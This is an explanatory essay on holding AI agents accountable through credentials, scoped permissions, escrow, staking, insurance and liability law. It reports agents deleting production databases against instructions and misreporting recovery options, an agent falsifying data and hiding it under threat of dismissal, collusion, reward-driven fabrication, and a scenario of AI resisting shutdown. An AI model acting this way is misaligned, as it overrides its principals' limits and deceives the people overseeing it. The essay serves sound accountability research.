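# Making AI agents answer for their decisions: credentials, scoped permissions, escrow, staking and insurance

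## What an AI agent can lose, and the parties involved

An AI agent is a program in which a trained AI model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Agents write and run code, change databases, answer customers and pay bills, often without a person approving each action. Firms sell them as services, by subscription or by the task. Hua, Peng and colleagues observe in *Quantifying Trust* (2026) that in most current deployments the user pays the fee up front and bears the remaining risk. When an agent makes a costly mistake, the loss therefore usually falls on the user.

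Other trades have long handled this with money and contracts. Builders post performance bonds, doctors and lawyers carry liability insurance, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Researchers and start-ups are now adapting these arrangements to AI agents and adding tools from computer security. Their proposals draw on five mechanisms: credentials that show who answers for an agent, permissions that limit what it may do, escrow that holds back payment, stakes that the provider forfeits after a breach, and insurance against the remaining risk.

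### Who is involved

The model is the trained AI system that chooses what to do next, but on its own it only produces output. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as the model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and the software around it. The agent acts by sending commands to tools. One agent can run as many separate instances, each with its own user, history and tools, much as one word processor can have many documents open.

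The provider is the firm that runs the agent and offers its services. The client is the person or firm the agent acts for. A third party is anyone else affected by the agent's actions. The provider often rents the model from another company, which could also be to blame if the agent causes harm.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane, that in April 2026 the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud host, Railway. PocketOS's customers, the rental firms, lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to pick up their cars. PocketOS got the data back two days later, as Geo News' *AI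 agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported, but until then these third parties bore part of the harm from a tool they had not chosen.

A simpler example, used throughout, is an agent that pays a company's suppliers. The company is the client, and the provider charges it $500 a month. The agent controls $5,000 of the client's money, called the entrusted funds, and can send it before anybody checks where it is going. The provider has promised to check each new payee before the first payment, for example by confirming that the bank details belong to the supplier, but it can save $300 by skipping these checks. The suppliers are third parties, and a supplier remains unpaid if its payment goes to a fraudster's account.

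The fee and the entrusted funds need different protection, and Hua, Peng and colleagues build their whole scheme on this distinction. A client can inspect a bad slide deck and refuse to pay for it, but when an agent moves money, the harm comes before the client can inspect anything. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it all to a leveraged bet that nobody authorised. There is no standard procedure for recovering money an agent has lost. A contract or a court may well oblige somebody to repay it, though, so Lichtenberg goes too far in writing that nobody currently has to.

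### The Replit case

A public incident in July 2025 showed what recourse looks like without any of the five mechanisms. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. During a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change the live system, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told him, wrongly, that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. The agent also generated an apology, which carried no penalty for anyone.

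Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and promised a postmortem. In the post that NDTV quotes, he also wrote, "We'll refund him for the trouble".

By the standards of customer service this was a decent response. It was also a favour. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that the refund rested on the chief executive's goodwill alone. Masad was answering a complaint that was already circulating on X, and a client without an audience might have heard less, or nothing. The size of a refund is a problem too. Lemkin had run up about $607 in usage charges on top of his plan, according to CPO Magazine, and a refund returns charges of that kind. It has no connection with what the database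 was worth. Had the data really been gone, Lemkin would have had his fees back and no database. (Contracts can build in the same mismatch: the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions.)

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues add that a client who makes a claim may need the provider's own logs, and so has to ask for evidence from the firm that would have to pay. Lemkin did not need such evidence because Masad conceded the facts at once.

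### Why ordinary accountability fits badly

People can be held to account partly because a person's body, name and bank account tend to stay together. Software lacks these ties, and a provider can copy an agent, restart it without its memory, or give it a new name in seconds. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell an invented story about a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent did it or on whose behalf.

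The agent also cannot pay. As Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities, so by default an agent owns nothing that a court could seize. Lawyers call a person who cannot pay for the harm they cause judgment-proof, and an agent considered apart from its provider is the extreme case. A bad record is also easy to escape if a new identity is free, because the provider can drop the old identity and start again with a clean one. The following sections call this an identity reset.

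Arbel and colleagues distinguish two remedies. Thin identity would link every action to a human being or firm, which can then answer for it. Thick identity would sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty could fall on the AI itself. They think the law will need both, because the people behind an agent cannot watch every decision it makes, and they propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property and lose it. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they quote as an opponent, holds that the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. The practical schemes are closer to Balkin's view. In both deposit systems described below, either the firm that runs the agent or a guarantor puts up the money, so thin identity is enough.

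### What can be taken away

Five things are within reach when an agent errs.

- **Access.** The client can revoke the agent's passwords and payment rights. This stops further damage, and it hurts the provider only if the client does not simply switch to another of the provider's agents.
- **Pay.** The client can withhold the $500 fee, provided that it has not already handed it over.
- **A deposit.** The provider can put up money in advance and forfeit it if someone shows that it broke a stated promise. How large the deposit must be is a matter for calculation.
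- **Reputation.** A public record of failures can cost the provider future work, for as long as the record stays attached to it.
- **The provider's other money.** A contract or a court can make the provider pay damages, up to whatever its terms allow and its bank account holds.

The provider bears all five losses, even where the paperwork names the agent. This is appropriate in the supplier example, because people at the provider, not the model, decided to save $300 on payee checks, and they can decide otherwise if skipping the checks costs them more than it saves. Errors in the model's own judgement are harder to prevent this way, because the threat of a loss helps only if the provider can respond by testing more, choosing a better model or restricting what the agent can do.

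### Preventing, deterring and compensating

People often use "accountability" to mean prevention, deterrence and compensation without distinguishing them. Prevention makes the harmful act impossible or stops it in time, as when a bank refuses a payment because the payee is not on the approved list. Deterrence leaves the act possible but ensures that whoever could have avoided it loses more than they gain from it. Compensation gives the injured party its money back.

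An arrangement can easily deter the provider without compensating the client, or the reverse. A fine that goes to the state may deter the provider but leave the client $5,000 short. An insurer that charges every provider the same premium may repay the client in full while giving the provider no reason to run its checks. Penalties also don't deter mistakes that reasonable care would not have caught.

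Most research on agents has focused on preventing failures. Hua, Peng and colleagues argue that prevention can never be complete because the models are random by nature, and no training removes the possibility of failure. Their conclusion would hold even without randomness, since a deterministic program can also give wrong answers. Some permitted actions will therefore go badly, and somebody will have to bear the loss.

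How much of that cost anyone can repay depends on the kind of harm. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sorts agents' actions into three groups. Some are reversible, such as an edit to a file that keeps its old versions, and need only an undo. Others are compensable. If an agent deletes too many database rows, for example, a backup may restore most of them, and the parties can measure and price the rest. The paper excludes the third group from its scheme because no one can credibly recover the damage or measure it in advance. This group includes leaks of private data and transfers that nobody can reverse, and the paper calls for a hard stop or human approval before the agent takes such actions.

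In another test, on a database, adding a deposit cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with permissions and local repair alone. The failures were artificial, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the gap is in real use. The test does show that a client can still lose money when the agent stays within its permissions and the repair runs as planned.

This sorting puts an irreversible payment to a fraudster, the central risk in the supplier example, among the excluded harms. A deposit is still possible. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues set a fixed payout for breaking a promise, such as a promise to pay only merchants on an approved list. Nobody has to measure the loss, but the payout may be far from the actual damage.

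The five mechanisms divide the work as follows:

- Credentials do little alone, but they give deterrence and compensation a named party to aim at.
- Scoped permissions, which limit the agent to certain actions, amounts, recipients or times and which software outside the model enforces, prevent harm.
- Escrow, in which someone other than payer and payee holds the money until an agreed condition is met, deters poor work and gives the client its fee back when the work fails.
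- Staking deters broken promises, and it compensates as well if the forfeited deposit goes to the injured party.
- Insurance compensates, and it deters only so far as careless providers pay more for cover or cannot get it.

### Signatures, hashes and blockchains

Software computes a **digital signature** from a message and a secret number called the private key, which the signer keeps. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. The signature does not reveal who holds the key, and a provider can still sign a false statement.

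A **hash** is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from data of any size. The same data always give the same hash. Changing one payment from $480 to $4,800 in a long log produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second log that matches the first one's hash. A provider can therefore give a client the hash of its payment log while keeping the log private. If a dispute arises, the provider produces the log and the client recomputes the hash to check whether the log has changed, though this check can't detect entries that were false from the start.

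A **blockchain** is a ledger of which many computers keep copies, with rules for agreeing on each new entry, so that no single firm can rewrite old entries unnoticed. Some blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and release it by fixed rules. A smart contract can pay a deposit to an injured client even when the provider refuses to cooperate. The full records need not be public. In the system of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, the provider keeps the full log because it may contain private data, and only hashes go on the blockchain. But a smart contract cannot check whether a supplier received its money, so somebody has to report that to it. For this reason, the deposit vault designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues does not guarantee that outside evidence is true.

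## Choosing who should bear the loss: the model, the agent's funds or the firm behind it

A penalty can change what an agent does only if it falls on someone or something that can act differently because of it. For the agent that pays suppliers, there are three options. The provider could tell the model that it will lose something if it pays an unchecked payee, set money aside in the agent's name for injured parties to draw on, or pay for the loss directly from its own funds. Each option has serious defenders, and there is now a fair amount of experimental evidence on the first, most of it from 2026.

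### A penalty described in the prompt

The simplest way to threaten a model is to write the threat into its instructions. Chatbot users have long recommended threats and offers of tips, and *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested both on five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, using difficult science and engineering questions. Some prompts offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to punch the model or report it to human resources. Neither tips nor threats reliably changed average accuracy. Accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, in ways that a user could not have predicted.

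Accuracy is a poor stand-in for obedience, though, because a threat can't give a model knowledge it lacks, while any model can decline to pay an unchecked supplier. In an early experiment on rule-breaking, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a stock trader with an illegal tip. It used the tip less often when the stated risk of detection was higher, but did not stop altogether. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

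*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a more useful test, with fines. Twelve models each acted as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat workspace and had to recommend a toner supplier. Their instructions included a state regulation that required suppliers to have an environmental certificate for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400. The test compared four levels of enforcement: no mention of a fine, a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, a $4,800 fine with a possible audit, and a $7,200 fine with a likely audit. With a $2,400 fine, breaking the rule saves money on average unless an audit is certain.

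When the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. The small fine cut its compliance to 34%, and the large fine brought it back to 100%. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Five of the twelve models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, stayed at 100%. But when the instructions merely mentioned that a regulation existed, Grok complied in 60% of runs without a fine and 8% with the small one. Each figure comes from 15 to 25 runs and has a confidence interval roughly 20 points wide, so small gaps between models mean little. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

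In the toner experiment, the company would have paid the fine, and nothing would have happened to the model either way. Gemini's pattern is what one would expect from a program that adds up its employer's costs, so it is very weak evidence about whether a model responds to a loss of its own. But the pattern gives the provider of the supplier agent a reason to keep the deposit out of the prompt. Some models, if told that an unchecked payment costs the provider $800, may treat that amount as the price of skipping the check. Okamoto and colleagues similarly recommend leaving the amounts of fines out of the instructions for models that show this pattern.

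Other sentences in the prompt affected compliance at least as much as the fine did. When the instructions mentioned the regulation and the small fine, and an employee added that the purchase was urgent, none of the twelve models complied with the regulation in more than 9% of runs. News that another company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. An agent that pays suppliers will constantly receive urgent requests, many from fraudsters, so the threat of a fine is a weak safeguard if one such message can override it.

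Models also respond far better to a penalty when the expected payoffs are calculated for them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between truthful and misleading reports on the factors behind an answer. One audit rule gave a higher payoff for leaving factors out, and another gave the highest payoff for the truthful report. When the expected payoff was printed next to each option, the models almost always switched to whichever report had the higher one. When they saw only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Real penalties usually resemble the second case. A deposit agreement, for example, does not list the agent's expected loss from each possible payment.

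*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether promises aimed at the agent itself affect its decisions. Agents working on financial audits received messages pushing them towards a particular judgement, some with a hint about career benefits. Compared with filler of the same length, the hint reduced movement towards that judgement by 5.8 points on the study's scale and made the agents 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter. Auditing standards prescribe escalation when auditors suspect an inducement, so the agents may simply have recognised an attempted bribe and followed the rule.

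Threatening an agent can make its behavior worse. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put an agent in charge of a company's financial files and told it that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal. The agent did the work properly under normal conditions, but under this threat it could manipulate data, hide the evidence and deny what it had done even when shown proof. The threat was tied to the company's results, which the agent could not honestly control, so falsifying them was the obvious way to avoid dismissal. A penalty for skipping a specific check would be less perverse, but it would still give the agent a reason to hide that it had skipped the check.

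*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found a different drawback in a simulated world where agents need energy to stay alive. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the route passed a poison zone, the danger affected whether agents carried out the task, and some hesitated at the zone's edge. The paper calls this a genuine survival instinct, which seems too strong. Models learn from human writing, in which characters usually avoid poison, and can reproduce the pattern with nothing at stake. Whatever the cause, every payment carries some risk to a payment agent's balance, and a client would not want the agent to leave honest suppliers unpaid to avoid that risk.

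### A balance the agent has to protect

A provider could go further and give the agent something that actually shrinks when the agent breaks a promise, such as a rating or an account balance. The agent would then encounter the loss while working instead of reading about it beforehand.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a simulated marketplace where models ran shops and wrote the product listings. A shop could attract buyers by inventing features, such as waterproofing. These false claims also drew complaints, which lowered the shop's star rating and reduced its sales in later rounds. Thirty shops competed over six rounds in each of thirty versions of the market. The four models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are all old now.

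The falling rating alone had almost no effect, as shops that lost sales for lying invented about as many features as shops that faced no penalty. The shops lied less when the software also inserted a short note, only after the rating had fallen, telling the model to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When the software kept this note in memory for the rest of the run, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When it did not keep the note, the shops went back to lying as soon as the rating recovered.

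Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, but their results allow a simpler explanation. A version of the note that appeared in every round made shops honest even where lying carried no penalty, so its wording must account for much of the effect. When the prompt explained that lies lead to complaints and lost sales, the models' stated reasoning often mentioned correcting their own conduct, but roughly half of the features they added were still invented. An account balance that drops without the agent being told will probably not influence it, and if a reminder has the same effect without the balance, the balance only adds expense for the provider.

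Memory can also preserve bad habits. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents, some running on GPT-6-Luna, that had learned to collude for a reward. The agents kept colluding after the researchers removed the reward, although their private reasoning showed that they had read the notice of its removal. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every run. So a provider that introduces a penalty after an agent has started work should not expect old habits to disappear, and may do better to restart the agent with a clean memory.

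None of these agents handled real money, but those in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) traded their users' funds for 21 days in a market that charged 2.3% per trade. The results are a valuable record of how such agents behave. However, they cannot show whether an agent takes more care when it has a balance to lose, because the capital belonged to the users and the data are observational.

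Claims that a stake makes the model itself behave better rest on analogy for now, because nobody appears to have tested staking directly on current models. A proper test would give two groups of agents the same payment tasks, but only one group would lose a real deposit after a verified breach. The researchers would also need to vary whether the model knew about the deposit, because a deposit that works only by influencing the provider should have the same effect whether or not the model knows about it.

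### Training, and choosing another model

Penalties in training work differently because they alter the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A fine is a number subtracted from the score, so it can work without the model being aware of it or disliking it.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used fines of this sort on models with one to two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A cheap automated judge scored most answers. Now and then an audit replaced its score with that of a better judge and deducted a fine if the cheap judge had been too generous:

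*reward* = *G* − *F* × max(0, *P* − *G* − *t*)

Here *P* is the cheap judge's score and *G* the better judge's, *t* is the gap that the researchers tolerated, and *F* sets how severe the fine is. They compared several combinations in which the chance of an audit multiplied by *F* always came to one. The economist Gary Becker's model of crime, from 1968, implies that such combinations should deter equally well. They did not:

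| Chance of an audit | Severity *F* | Comparisons won against the model before this training |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how training works. When fines are rare but very large, a few answers can dominate an update, whereas frequent small fines give a steadier signal. Nothing obviously similar happens when a firm makes decisions, so the result doesn't support small deposits. Audits at 5% without a fine reached 68.0%, which suggests that the fine contributed something beyond the better judge's scores.

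The same experiments also show how strongly training can push models towards bad behaviour. One of the cheap judges gave higher scores to confident, specific answers and could not check facts. Models trained on its scores invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of the test questions. Another judge rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on its scores left most plain factual questions unanswered. If a developer penalised payment errors and gave no credit for completed payments, the agent might well learn to make no payments.

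The provider of the supplier agent probably rents its model and cannot retrain it, but it can switch to another. The toner experiment suggests how much this could matter. Across all combinations of wording and enforcement, before the researchers added any pressure from managers or colleagues, the twelve models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' own descriptions of their training predicted how often a model would comply, so a provider has to run its own tests. It has more reason to pay for these tests if it has to cover bad payments itself.

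### A fund in the agent's name

Roman law faced a similar problem with enslaved people who ran businesses. A slave could not own property, and other traders had little reason to deal with someone from whom they could not recover a debt. The master could let the slave manage a sum called the *peculium*. It remained the master's property, but creditors of the slave's business could sue the master up to its value. This usually limited the master's loss to the fund while giving creditors something to claim against.

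The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital version in *The Laws of Robots* (2013) and elsewhere. The owner of a robot or software agent would set aside a known amount to guarantee its obligations. Suppose the provider sets aside $2,000 for the supplier agent, and the agent then sends the client's $5,000 to a fraudster. The client gets $2,000 back and loses $3,000, and the provider's other assets are safe. This may be fair if the client knows the figure in advance and decides how much money to entrust accordingly. The limit is harder to justify for a supplier or another third party who never agreed to it.

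Roman law also limited abuse by masters. If a master emptied the fund to cheat creditors, a court counted what he had taken out as though it were still there. If he had ordered the transaction himself, he owed the full debt. A digital fund would need both rules, since a provider can move money in seconds and also writes the agent's instructions. Unlike a payment agent, though, many slaves had their own reason to protect their *peculium*, because they were saving it to buy their freedom. A digital fund instead gives the provider that filled it a reason to be careful.

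*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. The court can do this without treating the ship as conscious. The paper treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI system could be open to sanctions without also gaining rights such as the vote. Its main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. A court could seize the agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

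Seizing an agent's capital makes sense because it gives the victim some money whatever goes on inside the agent. Arresting the software, as courts arrest ships, is less promising. An owner will usually pay to get a ship back because it is valuable and there is only one of it, but a provider that loses one copy of an agent can start another. Courts arrest ships because their owners are hard to reach, whereas the provider of a subscription service can normally be reached. For an agent with a living, solvent owner, the ship comparison therefore supports holding the owner liable.

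Some proposals would deliberately make agents independent of their owners. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, describes agents with their own blockchain wallets, which could earn, spend and enter into agreements without a human intermediary. New agents would have no assets to offer a lender, so Xu suggests that they pledge their reputation, and a default would damage their score. But a lower score doesn't repay the lender, and the agent may be able to escape it through an identity reset. Xu also concedes that nobody can imprison or fine an agent "in any meaningful way" and that machines lack motivation of their own. If so, an agent's wallet can compensate people for their losses, but it is hard to see how the threat of losing that money would deter the agent.

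In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents put up stakes and build reputations, but every agent has a traceable human owner, to whom its rewards and sanctions pass. This is meant to give owners a reason to control their own agents. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that good behaviour in the system as a whole depends on most owners being reasonable.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) shows that the cost of locking up money can also undermine the discipline a deposit is meant to create. Someone who posts $1,000 and breaks the promise loses the deposit once, while someone who keeps the promise forgoes the earnings on that money every month. If those earnings are high enough, giving up the deposit can look cheaper than maintaining it. In the paper's model, a larger stake strengthens discipline as long as *a* is smaller than 1 − *β*, where *a* is the return the locked money could have earned per period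 and *β* is the weight on next period's income relative to this period's. With *β* at 0.99 a month, the threshold is a return of 1% a month. This cost falls only on someone with another use for the money, which again describes the provider better than the AI model.

### Giving an AI something to lose

The boldest version of the idea comes from Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *How to Count AIs*. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers future AI systems that are highly capable and pursue goals at odds with ours. By default, humans would want to switch off or retrain such a system, which would give it reason to resist or strike first. Humans would foresee this and have more reason to act early. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side might prefer peace but neither can trust the other to keep it.

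Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the basic private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. People and AI systems could then trade in small steps, with each completed deal making the next one more valuable. An attack would mean losing all the future gains from trade. Because the AI could own property, courts could also take some of it after a breach.

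This argument concerns far more powerful systems than an agent that pays invoices, and it assumes that the system plans ahead for goals of its own. Even so, the supplier agent can illustrate a problem with it. An agent that is deterred by the threat of losing money will also be tempted by the chance to gain it. Suppose the agent has $2,000 of its own and controls $5,000 of the client's. Taking the client's money and forfeiting its own would leave it $3,000 ahead, if it could keep what it took. Raising its balance above $5,000 would remove that temptation, but a richer agent can also hire help, rent computers and survive without its provider. The concealment in *Survive at All Costs* is a small example of how an agent may protect itself from a penalty without behaving any better.

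An agent with other aims may not care about the balance. Salib and Goldstein can answer that money is useful for almost any aim, so even an AI with strange goals would want to keep it. That is a good answer for a system that persists over time and is free to spend, but today's payment agent often finishes its run when the invoices are paid. If its training pushes it only towards completing the current task, a fine next month won't affect what it does now. Developers could make fines matter by building agents with long lives and open-ended spending power, but this would create much of the danger that the fines were supposed to contain. For current systems, this looks like a bad trade. It might look better for a powerful AI that nobody can reliably switch off, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein had in mind.

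### The firm and its limited pockets

The firm that runs the agent doesn't have these motivation problems. Its managers understand losses, can foresee them, and control the payee checks, the agent's permissions and the choice of model. The main weakness of firm liability is that the firm may not have enough money to cover the loss.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how people take less care when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. In an invented example, the supplier agent has a 12% chance of losing the client's $5,000 without the payee checks and a 2% chance with them. The checks cost $300 and reduce the expected loss by $500 (10% of $5,000), so they are worth doing. A provider that must repay the whole loss will do them, but one that can lose only $2,000 will not, because the checks save it just $200.

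| Most that the provider can lose | What the checks save it on average | Does it pay to spend $300 on them? |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $500 | Yes |
| $3,000 | $300 | No difference |
| $2,000 | $200 | No |
| $500 | $50 | No |

This table is based on strict liability, under which the provider pays for every loss, even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it skipped the checks. Doing the checks then removes its entire 12% risk of having to pay, so it will do them if it has more than $2,500 to lose. A negligence rule therefore gives providers with little money a somewhat stronger incentive to be careful, but the client bears the 2% risk that remains after the checks, and someone has to prove that the provider was careless.

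Shavell also pointed out that a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes will take on too much risky business and buy too little insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise never have to pay. Both are a concern with young software companies. Suppose the provider has $200,000 in the bank and 200 clients, each of whom has entrusted $5,000 to the agent. The provider can easily repay one client, but if a bad update sends every client's money to the wrong accounts, it owes $1 million and can pay only 20 cents on the dollar.

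### What contracts take away

A firm can also limit its liability by contract, and then even a rich firm behaves like one too poor to cover the losses it causes. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite terms from OpenAI and Anthropic that have this effect by capping liability at twelve months of fees.

Suppose the supplier agent's provider uses a similar clause, which caps recovery at the fees the client has paid over the past year. After one month, the client can recover at most $500. The cap reaches $3,000, the break-even point in the table above, after six months, and $6,000 after a year, which would cover the entrusted funds. The protection is weakest in the first few months, when the client knows the agent least. If the client raised the entrusted funds to $50,000 at the same monthly fee, the cap would never cover more than $6,000 of it.

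The provider usually has its own contract with the company that supplies the model. If it pays that company $1,000 a month, a cap of twelve months' fees limits its claim to $12,000, even if a fault in the model caused the $1 million loss in the example. The provider would be liable to its clients for a fault it could not fix, and it could recover almost nothing from the supplier. But that liability also gives it a strong reason to test a new model version before switching to it.

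A cap binds only those who agreed to it, so it does not limit what a supplier can claim from the provider over a misdirected payment. The claim may still fail, because courts in many places are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In practice the supplier will turn to the client, who still owes the invoice. The client may then have to pay twice and try to recover the first payment from the provider, subject to the cap.

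### What the law now adds

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The provider of the supplier agent therefore could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the agent chose the fraudster's account on its own. It could still use other defences, including that it did not cause the loss, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with others. The law creates no new right to compensation, so the client must still establish a breach of contract, negligence or some other ground. It also does not remove liability caps or ensure that the provider has the money to pay.

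The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person by contract.

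The directive does not cover the supplier example, however. Only natural persons can claim, and the harm must be death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes do not count. A company whose money went to a fraudster therefore has no claim, and PocketOS would have had none for its production database, though a person might have one if an agent destroyed their family photographs. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. National contract and negligence law still govern business losses caused by agents, along with any liability cap the parties agreed to.

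### A rule for choosing

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident losses should fall on whoever could have avoided them at the lowest cost. With AI agents, that party may have no money, so the loss should fall on whoever can both change the agent's behaviour and pay for the harm.

In the supplier example, this is normally the provider, which can run the checks for $300 and replace the model if they keep turning up mistakes. If the most the provider could lose is below about $3,000, the client should ask for a deposit or insurance before handing over any money, or entrust the agent with less. But if the client's finance manager writes "pay this today, no time for checks", and the contract lets the client waive them, the client should bear the loss because it could have avoided it most easily. A provider that knows how easily urgent messages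 sway models should be cautious about letting clients waive checks.

The developer that trained the model should be among those liable when the fault lies in the training, since nobody further down the supply chain can correct it. The client should not have to prove which company was to blame. It can claim from the provider, which can then negotiate with the developer over who pays. The provider is better placed to do this because the client has never seen the contract between them. A fund in the agent's own name is a last resort for cases in which no owner can be found. It would compensate victims, but there is little reason yet to think that the risk of losing it will make the agent more careful.

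## Issuing credentials that lead from an agent to a responsible party

A provider will pay for its agent's mistakes only if the people who lost money can find out who the provider is. In the supplier example, the client knows because it signed a contract, but the client's bank and suppliers may see only a payment instruction or an email from unfamiliar software. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the attack was eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that a malicious operator could hide its involvement, and the victims would have nobody to claim from.

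An agent credential is a digitally signed statement about an AI agent that others can check. It can record, for instance, that a company answers for the agent or that a client has allowed it to make payments.

### How a delegation credential works

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, two standards that most people already use without noticing. OAuth lets one online service act for a user at another without the user's password. For example, a calendar app can read someone's flight bookings by presenting a token, a piece of data that the airline's system accepts as proof of permission. OpenID Connect adds a login, so that a service such as Google's can confirm to other websites who the user is.

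The scheme for agents uses three tokens:

- The **user ID token** identifies the person. The login service signs it, just as it does for an everyday login.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can and cannot do.
- The **delegation token** is the new part. The user signs it to authorise this agent to do certain things. It includes hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can swap in a different user or agent.

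For the supplier agent, the process would go like this:

1. The client's finance manager logs in, and the login service issues a user ID token.
2. The manager registers the agent with the login service, and the agent gets its own ID token. The provider's software could do this in the background.
3. The manager signs a delegation token that sets out the agent's task, its limits and an expiry date.
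4. The agent sends the tokens to the bank along with a payment request.
5. The bank checks the signatures and the expiry date, asks the login service whether anyone has revoked the tokens, and compares the request with the limits. It then pays or refuses, and logs the result.
6. If the manager wants to stop the agent, she revokes the delegation token, and the bank's next check should fail.

The table below shows what the credential might contain, using invented values. Several entries come from *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by ChainIT, which sells software for this purpose.

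| Field | Supplier agent |
|---|---|
| Who gives the authority | The client, through its finance manager |
| Who runs the agent | The provider, with its company registration number |
| Which agent | An identifier for this instance, and its public key |
| Purpose | Paying the client's supplier invoices |
| Permitted payees | Suppliers on the client's list |
| Limits | $1,000 per payment, $5,000 in total |
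| Valid | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Passing authority to other agents | Not allowed |
| Where to check for revocation | A web address at the login service |

A delegation token leads back to whoever gave the authority, in this case the client. The bank needs this to know whose money it may move. But the provider should normally bear the loss if it skipped the payee checks, so the credential has to name the provider too. Hadfield and colleagues would make this a standard entry, alongside the models the agent uses and the tests it has undergone.

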